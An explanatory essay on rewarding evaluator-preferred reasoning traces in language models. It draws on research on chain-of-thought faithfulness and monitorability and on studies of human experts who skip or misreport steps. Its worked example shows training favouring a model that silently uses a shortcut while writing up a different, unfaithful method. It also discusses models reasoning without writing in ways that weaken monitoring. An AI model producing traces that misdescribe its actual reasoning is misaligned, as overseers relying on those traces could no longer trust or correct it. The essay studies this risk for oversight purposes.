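# Rewarding human-preferred reasoning when expert reasoning looks different

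## What it means to reward reasoning as well as answers

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, check a sum, and backtrack. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. Writing it helps models with hard problems, and people can read it to check an answer or supervise a model that acts on its own.

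Developers train models partly with rewards, which are numerical scores that make high-scoring outputs more likely. A developer can reward only right answers, or can also reward evaluator-preferred reasoning, meaning a reasoning trace with the structure, detail and style that graders score highly. Graders tend to like orderly, complete reasoning, but skilled people often don't reason that way. They skip steps, and the explanation they give afterwards can differ from what they did. If something similar holds for models, rewarding good-looking reasoning could steer a model away from a method that works, or train it to describe a method it didn't use.

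### How a model comes to write a trace

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The human writing that models first learn from is full of worked solutions, proofs and people arguing with themselves, so a short instruction to work step by step is often enough to make a model write out a reasoning trace. Further training makes models do this consistently. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off in their top models.

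One kind of further training is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect problems with finished traces and answers, written by people or other models, and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token of those examples. The model picks up whatever the examples contain, including their tone, their length and how often they include checks, and it also picks up their omissions. If the writer of an example found the answer by a messy search and then wrote a clean derivation, the model can learn only from the clean derivation.

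Reinforcement learning gives the model nothing to copy. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores each attempt, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. In the version that DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and an attempt's score counts only relative to the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

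Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the whole of each right attempt, including its reasoning trace, more likely and the whole of each wrong attempt less likely.

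A reward that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. It still shapes the trace, because the trace is part of the attempt. Double-checking becomes more common if attempts that include it are right more often, and a pointless verbal tic can survive if it does no harm. But an outcome reward cannot favour one route over another when both lead to right answers equally often. A developer who cares about the route has to grade the text of the trace. The grader may be a person, a second model trained on people's judgments, or a general-purpose model with a written rubric. It may grade the trace as a whole or, in process supervision, each step separately.

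### Capability, faithfulness and legibility

Capability is how often the model gets the task right. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check the reasoning. The three are easy to confuse because a good mathematics lesson has them all.

A model can have capability, faithfulness or legibility without the other two. Suppose we ask three models whether 391 is prime. (It isn't, because 391 = 17 × 23.) The first gets nearly all such questions right, including this one, because its training data contained long lists of primes. Its trace is a string of broken half-words that had no effect on the answer, so the model is capable, but its trace is neither faithful nor legible. The second model tries dividing by 7, 11 and 13, gives up, and answers "prime". Its trace records these steps faithfully, but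 in a private shorthand that no reader could decode, and the answer is wrong. The third model writes in plain English that 391 is odd, that its digits add up to 13 so 3 does not divide it, that it does not end in 5 or 0, and that it is therefore prime. This trace is legible enough that anyone can spot the hole in it. But the answer is wrong, and the trace is unfaithful because it never mentions what produced that answer, a loose association between primes and a final digit of 1.

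Researchers can measure capability by counting right answers. To measure legibility, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model mark traces from 0 to 4 on whether the user could follow them. A trace can earn full marks even if it is confused or gives the reader no information about the final answer. They therefore separately mark coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, use a stricter definition. They call solutions legible to a checker if the checker accepts the right ones and is not fooled by wrong ones that look similar. This definition does not consider how the model actually arrived at a solution, and they say that a model can have legibility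 without an account of its reasoning, or the reverse.

Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a line of reasoning. A grader sees only the text, so it can reward legibility and coverage but not faithfulness itself, since a true record of the reasoning and a skilful reconstruction can use the same words.

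### Working memory and report

When a human expert skips a step on paper, they have usually still done it in their head. This is much less certain for a model. Each token comes from a single run of the network, which can do only so much computation, and the next run starts from the text so far. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the trace as hidden computation moved out into a sequence of tokens that later runs can reuse. The written tokens give the model extra steps of computation and a working memory for intermediate results, so a model that leaves out a line may not do that calculation at all.

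Ariel and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics and compared step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of direct answer. For the first, they asked for the final answer with no working. For the second, they forced a direct answer by writing its opening themselves and cutting the model off a few words later. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max scored 16.0 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with forced answers, but only 2.7 points higher than with requested ones. The gains differed because the model, when asked for only the answer, still replied at length on 79% of the problems, and every long answer in a sample contained a reasoning step. Among 29 smaller models, on the problems where they replied at length despite being asked for only the answer, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and step-by-step answers 46.9%.

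Models are quickly getting better at reasoning without writing, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems and allowed them no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this kind of ability to base models that predict text better and to some changes in architecture. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists such trends as a concern for monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its trace. A model may therefore be able to silently perform a step that its predecessor had to write down.

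The trace can also be a report, written for a reader without helping the model reach its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the model settles on an answer first and then produces plausible reasoning that played no part in it. Many traces are probably a mix, with some lines helping to produce the answer and others only narrating. A written step is load-bearing if the model would be less likely to reach its answer without it.

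Researchers look for load-bearing steps by altering them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took written solutions that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had got right. They altered one step (turning a 2 into a 7, for instance), deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On grade-school mathematics, the altered step led to a wrong final answer only 3.9% of the time, and the model nearly always reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On harder problems of logic and language, the figure was 40.9%. Because the two sets had received different kinds of alteration, Jia and Mu also tried numerical changes on harder arithmetic, where 64.5% of the altered steps led to a wrong answer. They interpret these results to mean that the trace is decorative when a task is easy for the model and becomes load-bearing as the task gets harder. The test doesn't quite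 match the definition above, because it measures whether a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. A model that notices and corrects a wrong step might still have failed if the step had been missing.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of facts about invented words, two to six links long, and had them state each link before answering. They then replaced the network's internal activity at one stated link with the activity from a run in which that link had come out differently, and checked whether the final answer switched to exactly the one the replacement implied. In Qwen3-4B it did so for about 77% of stated steps. The usual test, which only edits the text of a step, put the share at 88%, which suggests that it overstates how often the answer depends on a stated step. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the internal activity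 gave 55% overall, falling from 68% on two-link chains to 30% on six-link ones. So the weaker model's answers depended less on its stated steps when problems were harder, the opposite of what Jia and Mu found. The tasks are quite different, since no model can recall a fact about a newly invented word, and all these models are small, so neither set of percentages is strong evidence about frontier systems. Both experiments show that steps which look alike on the page differ in whether the answer depends on them.

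A reasoning trace may be unfaithful even if the model's answer depends on every line of it, because the answer may also depend on something the model didn't write down.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer scores each attempt like this:

reward = correctness + w × evaluator score

Correctness is 1 or 0, the evaluator's score for the trace runs from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the developer gives that score. DeepSeek-AI, for example, used a sum of this kind when it added a readability term directly to the reward for its R1 model. The numbers that follow are invented.

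Suppose the problems are multiplications like 98 × 102. Method A uses a shortcut. The numbers are 2 below and 2 above 100, so the product is 100² − 2², or 9,996, and the trace contains little more than "10,000 − 4". Method A is right on 80% of the whole set of problems, but the evaluator prefers to see the working and gives its traces 0.3. Method B is long multiplication with every line written out. It has more steps where an error can occur and is right 70% of the time, but the evaluator gives its traces 0.9.

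The average reward is 0.8 + 0.3w for method A and 0.7 + 0.9w for method B. These are equal when 0.6w = 0.1, so B has the higher average reward once w exceeds about 0.17. Training then favours B, even though it gets ten more problems in every hundred wrong. The model becomes less capable, and its trace accurately records the worse method it now uses.

With method C, the model silently uses the shortcut to get the answer, then writes out the long multiplication as if it had worked that way. It is right 80% of the time and its traces score 0.9.

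| Weight w | A: shortcut, brief trace | B: full steps, really used | C: shortcut, written up as full steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

C scores 0.1 higher than B at any weight, and 0.6w higher than A. The unfaithful trace, C, therefore gets a higher reward than either whenever w is positive. Accuracy doesn't fall, so a developer who watched only accuracy and evaluator scores would see no problem. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, and C only has to turn up among the attempts often enough to be reinforced.

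A natural safeguard is to always reward a right answer more than a wrong one, however appealing the wrong one's trace. Kirchner and colleagues build that condition into their reward. The sum above already meets it for any w below 1, yet B still overtakes A at w = 0.17, because the condition compares single attempts while training responds to the average reward over many. Adding the evaluator's score only when the answer is right helps a little. The average rewards become 0.8 × (1 + 0.3w) for A and 0.7 × (1 + 0.9w) for B, which raises the crossing point to about 0.26 but does not address C.

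C is unavailable when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. If it can only use the shortcut by writing "10,000 − 4", then replacing those words with long multiplication removes the calculation, and the model is really doing B. The choice is then between A and B, and getting the preferred reasoning means losing accuracy. There are also cases in between. Because the model writes its answer after the trace, a mistake in the made-up long multiplication might lead it to a wrong answer, much as the altered steps did in Jia and Mu's test. Suppose this lowers C's accuracy to 75%. At w = 0.1, C's reward is 0.84, still above A's 0.83, and the developer loses both accuracy and faithfulness.

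The evaluator's preference doesn't always conflict with the outcome reward. If long multiplication were right 85% of the time, both would favour B, which would beat A and C at every weight. A different evaluator could also reduce the conflict. A's score of 0.3 depends partly on who is judging, and an evaluator who recognised the difference of two squares and was content with a sentence explaining it might have given the shortcut 0.9.

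The difference between B and C matters to anyone who wants to oversee a model by reading its trace. B gives the reader a weaker model with a trace that can be trusted, while C leaves the model as strong as before but with a trace describing a calculation that did not happen. Rewarding the reasoning evaluators prefer could therefore reduce capability, if B displaces A, or faithfulness, if C does. It could also reduce neither, if the preferred method was already the best one. Research on human experts can help show whether the people who solve problems best reason in the way judges like to see, and so how far apart A and B are. Experiments on models can help show what training does once the evaluator's score is part of the reward.

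## Geometry experts who skip steps

A school geometry proof is complete only if every line follows from earlier lines and the student names the definition, postulate or theorem that permits it. Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, recorded skilled people working on such proofs and found that they wrote the proofs line by line but did not plan them that way.

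Koedinger and Anderson's solvers were two graduate students in mathematics, two psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and a high-school geometry teacher. Four of them solved one problem each and the fifth solved eight, all talking aloud as they worked, which gave 12 transcripts. Koedinger and Anderson divided each transcript into planning, when the solver was looking for a solution, and execution, when the solver wrote out or explained a finished plan. For each transcript, they then drew a graph of every inference in the final proof and marked the ones the solver had mentioned while planning. They counted the rest as skipped.

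The finished proofs contained a total of 97 steps, and the solvers skipped more than half of them while planning. The fuller 1990 article, *Abstract planning and perceptual chunks*, describes experts as focusing on the key steps and skipping the less important ones.

### One proof in seven steps and in two

One of the problems concerns a triangle ABC with a point D on side AC. Angle ADB is a right angle, and BD bisects angle ABC. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. A textbook proof takes seven steps.

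| | Textbook step | Reason | Mentioned while planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AC is perpendicular to BD | They meet at a right angle | Yes |
| 2 | Angle ADB = angle CDB | Perpendicular lines make equal adjacent angles | No |
| 3 | Angle ABD = angle CBD | BD bisects the angle at B | No |
| 4 | BD = BD | Anything equals itself | No |
| 5 | Triangles ABD and CBD are congruent (same shape and size) | Two angles and the side between them match | Yes |
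| 6 | AD = CD | Congruent triangles have equal corresponding parts | No |
| 7 | D is the midpoint of AC | Definition of a midpoint | No |

The last column records what one expert did. He had a plan in 13 seconds. He read that ADB was a right angle, said "perpendicular on both sides" and marked the diagram. Then he read that BD bisected the angle at B, marked the two halves, and said that he was done. He made two inferences. He didn't state the second while planning, but he started talking about congruent triangles as soon as he explained himself, so Koedinger and Anderson take the second inference to be that the triangles were congruent. He didn't read what he was supposed to prove until the middle of his explanation.

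### How a familiar figure replaces a chain of steps

Koedinger and Anderson built a computer simulation of this kind of planning, the Diagram Configuration model. Its basic unit of knowledge is a familiar figure and the facts about it. For a pair of congruent triangles that share a side, the model stores five facts: two pairs of equal sides and three pairs of equal angles. It also stores six combinations of two facts, any one of which is enough to prove the triangles congruent. Once a solver has one of those combinations, all five facts become available at once.

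In the proof above, the right angle at D leads the expert to recall another stored figure, for perpendicular lines, which includes the fact that the two angles at D are equal. The second given makes the angles at B equal. Those two facts are one of the six sufficient combinations, so the triangles are congruent, and the expert knows at once that AD = CD, AB = CB and angle A = angle C. He could declare himself finished without reading the goal because he had already established everything the figure contained, including whatever he was asked to prove.

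The model also predicts that experts will tend to mention facts that describe a whole figure ("these lines are perpendicular", "these triangles are congruent") and skip facts about its parts. This was right for 80 of the 97 steps. However, Koedinger and Anderson developed the model from experts' verbal reports, and one person supplied eight of the 12 protocols, so it still needs testing on new solvers.

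Planning with figures also makes a proof much easier to find. For one of the harder problems, Koedinger and Anderson estimated how many intermediate states a blind search would visit before it reached the shortest solution. The estimate was more than a million states for the seven-step solution using textbook rules, and at most eight for the three-step solution using the model's figures. Nobody searches blindly, so the real advantage must be smaller, but an expert who had to plan in textbook steps would still be choosing among far more possible moves.

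### Chunks in chess

The idea that experts handle a familiar pattern as one unit, or chunk, comes from research on chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. In the middle-game positions, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

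The master therefore didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon argue that short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps five, but that a master's items are bigger. A beginner remembers single pieces, while a master remembers a castled king with its pawns as one chunk. Five chunks of four or five pieces each would cover most of the pieces on a board.

Three players is a very small sample, but several replications support the central finding that masters group pieces into larger units, which *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes as "beyond doubt". The result for random boards needed correcting. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields, and found that experts keep some advantage on scrambled material.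 The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after they adjusted for weak results that had probably gone unpublished. They suggest that a few small patterns remain by chance when material is shuffled, and that experts notice more of them because they know more patterns. If they are right, the correction strengthens the case for chunks.

Remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move, and Koedinger and Anderson say that the role of chunks in problem solving was not well established when they wrote. Their geometry model was meant to show in detail how experts could use chunks to do some of their reasoning. Chase and Simon had already suspected this. They write that years of practice turn slow, deliberate deduction into "fast, unconscious perceptual processing", which is so quick that a player probably cannot describe it accurately. So asking a master for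 more detail might produce a longer explanation that is no more accurate.

### Working forward from what is given

The geometry expert who finished before reading the goal was working forward from the given facts to whatever followed from them. Physicists do this too. *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) reviews a 1978 study by Simon and Simon that compared one expert with one novice on problems about motion in a straight line.

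In an invented example, a car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second per second for 5 seconds, and the question is how far it goes. People can work forward or backward to the answer using the same equations. Someone working forward says, "Ten metres a second at the end, five on average, so 25 metres." Someone working backward starts from the distance, recalls that it equals average speed times time, sees that the average speed is missing, finds an equation for it that requires the final speed, and continues until the problem supplies every quantity needed.

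Simon and Simon's expert worked forward and was about four times as fast as the novice. He often stated a result without mentioning the formula behind it, while the novice stated the formula, rearranged it and put in the numbers as separate steps. The novice also made about five comments per problem on the work itself, such as plans, doubts and remarks about errors, compared with one for the expert. In 1980, Larkin, McDermott, Simon and Simon built computer models of both styles. The expert model picks an equation and applies it in a single step. In a summary of their paper, Hambrick (1998) reports that experts name the quantity they are substituting but not the equation that produced it.

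Chi and colleagues remark that the novice's approach looks more sophisticated than the expert's because it keeps the goal in view. A grader whose rubric rewarded stated plans, named formulas and self-checking would probably have given the novice the higher mark. The comparison involves only one expert and one novice, so it is more an illustration than a finding. It also depends on the problem being easy for the expert, since Chi and colleagues note that experts go back to planning from the goal on harder problems.

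### Learning to skip

On one account, people learn to skip steps because practice merges small steps into bigger ones. The National Research Council's *Modeling Expertise* (1991), a review by a US scientific advisory body, describes how rules that people repeatedly use together combine into one larger rule, so that one set of conditions triggers a whole sequence of actions. In *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998) point out that people's new strategies for mental arithmetic often replace several intermediate steps with a single act of recall. For example, a child who once counted up from 8 to find 8 + 5 eventually just remembers 13.

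Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite Blessing and Anderson's (1996) work on how people learn to skip steps as evidence that, as learners improve, they also stop mentioning worked examples when they talk through problems. They treat this as one sign that the learner has moved from copying an example to using a rule.

Koedinger and Anderson doubt that merging explains the geometry experts. The experts skipped particular steps and kept others, but if practice simply joined neighbouring steps, there would be no reason for some joins to be likelier than others. The experts also could not always fill in a skipped step at once. Merging implies that the small steps stay easy to recall, since experts still need them whenever they write out a proof. Koedinger and Anderson therefore think that the experts had learned to see diagrams differently, rather than building their large steps from the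 textbook's small ones.

Their second argument would be stronger if they had said how often the experts got stuck. Each account could also be true of a different skill, with arithmetic relying more on recall and geometry more on perception. The difference matters when someone asks for the missing steps, because a person who merged the steps can separate them again, while a person who learned to see the figure may have to work them out.

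### Three reasons for a missing step

The two-step plan leaves out five of the seven textbook steps. The protocol and the model together suggest that these five are missing for three different reasons.

Steps 2, 4 and 6 are probably missing because the solver recognised a pattern instead of working through them. The clearest case is BD = BD. The shared side is built into the model's stored figure, with no separate fact about it, so a solver who recognises the figure never has to consider whether the side equals itself. The solver also gets the equal angles at D and the equal lengths AD and CD as parts of a figure, without the theorems that a textbook would use to derive them.

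Step 3 is different because the expert marked the two halves of the angle at B on the diagram as he read the second given. He had evidently noticed that they were equal but didn't say so.

He postponed step 7. He couldn't have concluded that D was the midpoint while planning, because he did not yet know he had been asked about it. According to Koedinger and Anderson, a plan generally leaves gaps of one to three steps, which the solver fills during the write-up from memory or by a new search.

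Koedinger and Anderson's count does not distinguish these cases, since it records only whether a solver mentioned a step. A grader would not see any difference in the written solutions either. But a grader who insists on every step gets something different in each case.

If the solver computed a skipped step silently, requiring the solver to write it out works well, because a few extra words make the record more complete and keep it equally truthful. If the solver postponed the step, requiring it in the finished proof is useful because this checks that the gap can be closed. But requiring it in the plan makes the solver stop for routine work before knowing whether the plan needs it.

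If the solver used a pattern in place of the step, there is no record of the step. The solver can add the missing line afterwards, but the valid proof that results won't show how the solver found it, just as the model in the earlier example used a shortcut but wrote up long multiplication. The solver could instead give up the pattern and plan in textbook steps. The written proof would then match the solver's reasoning, but the search would be larger again. Koedinger and Anderson never asked anyone to do this, so their experiment gives a reason to expect a loss of capability but doesn't measure one.

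A valid proof is enough for a reader who wants to check that D is the midpoint, even if the expert composed it after the fact. But such a proof gives a false account of how the expert found the answer, so a reader trying to predict how the expert will handle the next problem would learn more from "perpendicular on both sides, and we're done".

### Filling in the steps, and getting them wrong

Graders still have good reasons to ask for steps, and experts can usually supply them. In the execution phase, all five solvers filled in the steps they had skipped. The one with the 13-second plan began his explanation by pointing out the shared side, the step he had least reason to think about while planning. Koedinger and Anderson observed delays, but the solvers finished their proofs.

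A complete list of steps can still leave out why the expert chose them. The National Research Council discusses the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, who taught by solving problems aloud in front of students. To find a relationship between the roots of two polynomials, he tried a simpler case, then dismissed the roots it gave because he saw nothing in them that would generalise. The students heard every step but not how he could tell that the roots wouldn't generalise, which he may not have been able to explain.

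The other reason to ask is that a shortcut can be wrong. The model's figure for triangles with a shared side has five facts, which make ten possible pairs, and only six of those pairs prove the triangles congruent. Suppose two triangles share a side of length 8, each has another side of length 5, and in each the angle opposite that second side is 30°. The third side can be about 9.9 or about 3.9, so the triangles may not be congruent. A solver who had memorised this pair as sufficient would announce "congruent" as quickly and confidently as the expert did. Having to name the theorem would expose the mistake, because no such theorem exists.

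The five geometry solvers made no errors of this kind, since every inference in their plans led to a statement they could prove. This suggests their shortcuts were reliable, but they were experienced people working on school problems, where the familiar figures nearly always apply. Studies of other experts give better evidence of what happens when a case doesn't fit the patterns. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in particular openings. Outside their own openings, these players did worse at both recall and problem solving by about one standard deviation in skill, enough to make a grandmaster play like an ordinary master. The National Research Council cites a study in which expert dermatologists were faster and more accurate than novices on typical cases but slower on unusual ones.

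According to the review, the slower dermatologists took longer because they had no stored pattern to match and had to reason step by step, as novices do. The physicists who went back to planning from the goal on hard problems made the same switch. Experts thus seem to write or think in full steps when they need to, so a grader who demands full steps on every problem is demanding them mostly where the expert has a better method. Skipping steps is most dangerous when an unfamiliar problem looks like a familiar one, because the expert then sees no reason to slow down.

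## Surgeons who leave out decisions when they teach

The geometry experts skipped steps while planning, when nobody had asked them to explain everything. Surgeons who teach an operation have good reason to explain it fully, because their students will later perform it on patients. Studies of these surgeons show how much of their own skill experts can describe when they try to describe all of it.

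### Three surgeons and a list of 46 steps

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. The surgeon steadies the windpipe with one hand, cuts through the skin at the front of the neck, opens the membrane underneath and puts in a breathing tube. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching this operation, then interviewed each of them about it. They interviewed three more surgeons in the same way, drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps and checked the transcripts of the teaching against the list.

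| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons therefore mentioned only about 18 of the 46 steps. They also tended to say what to do without saying how, and explained how to perform just 13% of the actions. A student told to "make a vertical incision", for example, also needs to know how long the cut should be and what to do with the other hand.

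In the interviews, the surgeons recalled an average of 20 steps unprompted and 31 once the interviewer asked specific questions. Prompting recovered 11 of the 26 steps they had missed, and the other 15 never came up.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons, all regarded by their department as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible, so that they wouldn't hold anything back to spare a beginner. The surgeons still mentioned only 46% to 61% of the essential steps and explained how to do 26% to 50% of them. They mentioned 25% to 43% of the decisions, which included whether the bowel was clean enough, whether the patient was tolerating the procedure, and how hard one can push without causing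 harm. The figure for decisions comes from five items and three people, so it would be weak evidence alone, but other studies have found similar results. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports that surgeons who described an operation without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation. They write that experts have "literally lost access" to the decisions they make, because after years of practice a skill no longer needs conscious attention. This can't be the whole explanation, since the cricothyrotomy surgeons recovered 11 steps as soon as someone asked the right questions. Some of the omissions may also be ordinary forgetting, because even expert surgeons rarely perform a cricothyrotomy.

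The lists are also open to question because they combine the accounts of several surgeons, and a step that one surgeon never mentions may be a step that surgeon doesn't take. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for a colonoscopy, so they built their list from interviews with the same three surgeons, all conducted by one analyst. The percentages therefore measure how far one expert's account falls short of what several experts can produce together, not how far it falls short of what that expert actually did.

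### How an interviewer gets the steps back

The interviews used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out the knowledge and decisions behind a skilled performance. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe how they applied it to the cricothyrotomy:

1. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately. Each surgeon described the goal, the equipment, the main steps, when to operate and when not to, every action and decision, the conditions for choosing each alternative, and the standard for success.
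2. They turned each transcript into an ordered description of the procedure and sent it back to the surgeon for correction.
3. They merged the corrected versions into one document, which all six surgeons reviewed.
4. They picked out the critical decisions, combined them with the actions, and wrote a checklist and teaching materials.

What this kind of interview uncovers depends largely on the questions. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides scripts for it. In one, the interviewer asks about the expert's most recent case, turns the story into a timeline and lets the expert correct it. The two then go through the timeline line by line, and the interviewer asks what information the expert needed at each point and how the case compared with typical ones. In another, the interviewer asks about times when the equipment indicated one thing and the expert's own judgment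 another. These questions prompt the expert to recall particular moments, whereas a request to describe the procedure would probably produce the textbook version. Sullivan and colleagues went through the surgeons' own videos and asked about those. In the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, two to four experts first break a filmed operation down into phases and steps, and the interviewer works from that breakdown.

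The method takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of one common procedure took about 30 hours.

Hoffman also gives an example of what such interviews can find. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the buildings in the city centre she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. The rule was very useful, but Hoffman remarks that no formal operating procedure would include it. He thinks everyone who works in a complex setting has methods like this, many of which depart from what they are supposed to do. Experts may therefore leave a method out of an official explanation because it would look improper, even when they know they used it. A model rewarded for respectable-looking reasoning has a similar incentive to leave such methods out of its reasoning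 trace.

Training based on these interviews seems to help. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to either a conventional cricothyrotomy lesson or one built from the interviews. Surgeons who didn't know which lesson each trainee had received then scored them as they operated on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the conventional group averaged 15.14. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test.

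Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, combined the results of several trials of this kind. Surgical trainees in the interview-based groups outscored conventionally trained ones by an average of 1.36 standard deviations on knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 on technique. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the interview-based groups would know the procedure better than about 91% of conventionally trained trainees and perform it better than about 98%. These effects are very large for an educational method, but each comes from only four small trials, and Edwards and colleagues had some concerns about the overall risk of bias.

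Some of the advantage may also have come from things other than the recovered steps. In Campbell's trial, one of the surgeons who had helped write the reference document taught the interview-based group, and the learners practised with an aid based on the checklist that the graders used. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, criticise earlier trials more broadly, because they tended to change the design of the lesson along with the source of its content. A well-organised lesson might work better than a badly organised one even if both contained the same steps.

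The benefit also depended on the learner. The two trials that tested only medical students found no advantage in technique. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some surgical experience before they can use the extra detail.

For teaching, it doesn't matter how an expert comes up with a missing step, as long as the step is correct. A surgeon asked how she knew when to stop pushing might remember a change in resistance or infer that there must have been one. Either answer can go on the checklist, but only the remembered one is a report of what happened.

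### Incomplete or wrong

An explanation that leaves out a decision is incomplete, but it can also be wrong if it includes a reason that had no influence. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often give such reasons without realising it. In their view, people usually explain a judgment using everyday theories about what would plausibly cause it, rather than a memory of how they reached it. Their explanations are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible; otherwise, they sincerely name something else. Even correct explanations, they argue, come from a theory that happens to fit rather than from introspection.

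In one experiment they review, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, in conditions that made them feel they had chosen to do so, and their opinions then moved towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions, though a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. In another experiment, by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes listened to what they believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, yet they did not say they were any less frightened.

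Both experiments concern attitudes and fears that someone had secretly manipulated, which are very different from a surgeon's decisions or a mathematician's proof. A questionnaire may also miss a small change in how frightened someone feels. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's supporting experiment found clear signs that people did have access to their mental processes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that sincere explanations can be wrong, but they do not establish how often experts' explanations are wrong.

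Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. They proposed that people who think aloud voice whatever they are attending to in short-term memory. People can say verbal thoughts directly but have to translate images into words, which takes some work but adds nothing new. When asked for reasons or motives, however, they may have to infer an answer because they never attended to the information requested. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports other researchers had found.

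Timing matters because memories of a single attempt fade quickly, and it matters even more for practised skills. Ericsson and Simon note that when people repeat a task, their thinking becomes automated and leaves few or no intermediate states to report. If a researcher waits until the end of a session to ask "How did you do these tasks?", people are likely to answer partly with a general theory of the task. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reports that people who spoke while making decisions revealed more intermediate steps than people who described their decisions afterwards. Later accounts are also prone to fabrication.

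Ericsson and Simon give an example of how to tell a memory from an inference. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they broke a problem into subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because they could easily say yes without remembering anything. But if someone immediately describes a particular subgoal that fits both the problem and the other evidence about how they solved it, it is hard to see how they could do that without remembering it.

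The two papers in this exchange are closer than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, which treats the exchange as typical of how polarised psychologists were over introspection. Ericsson and Simon accept that people who explained their motives afterwards were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them, but they defend the practice of speaking thoughts as they occur.

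If a surgeon makes an automated decision while thinking aloud, the explanation should have a gap there, which leaves it incomplete but not false. A listener who insists on filling the gap may get a real memory or a plausible guess, and can't easily tell which. Sullivan and colleagues asked for both accuracy and completeness when they told surgeons to think out loud and to describe every step and decision. A grader who gives higher marks to more complete explanations rewards guesses along with memories.

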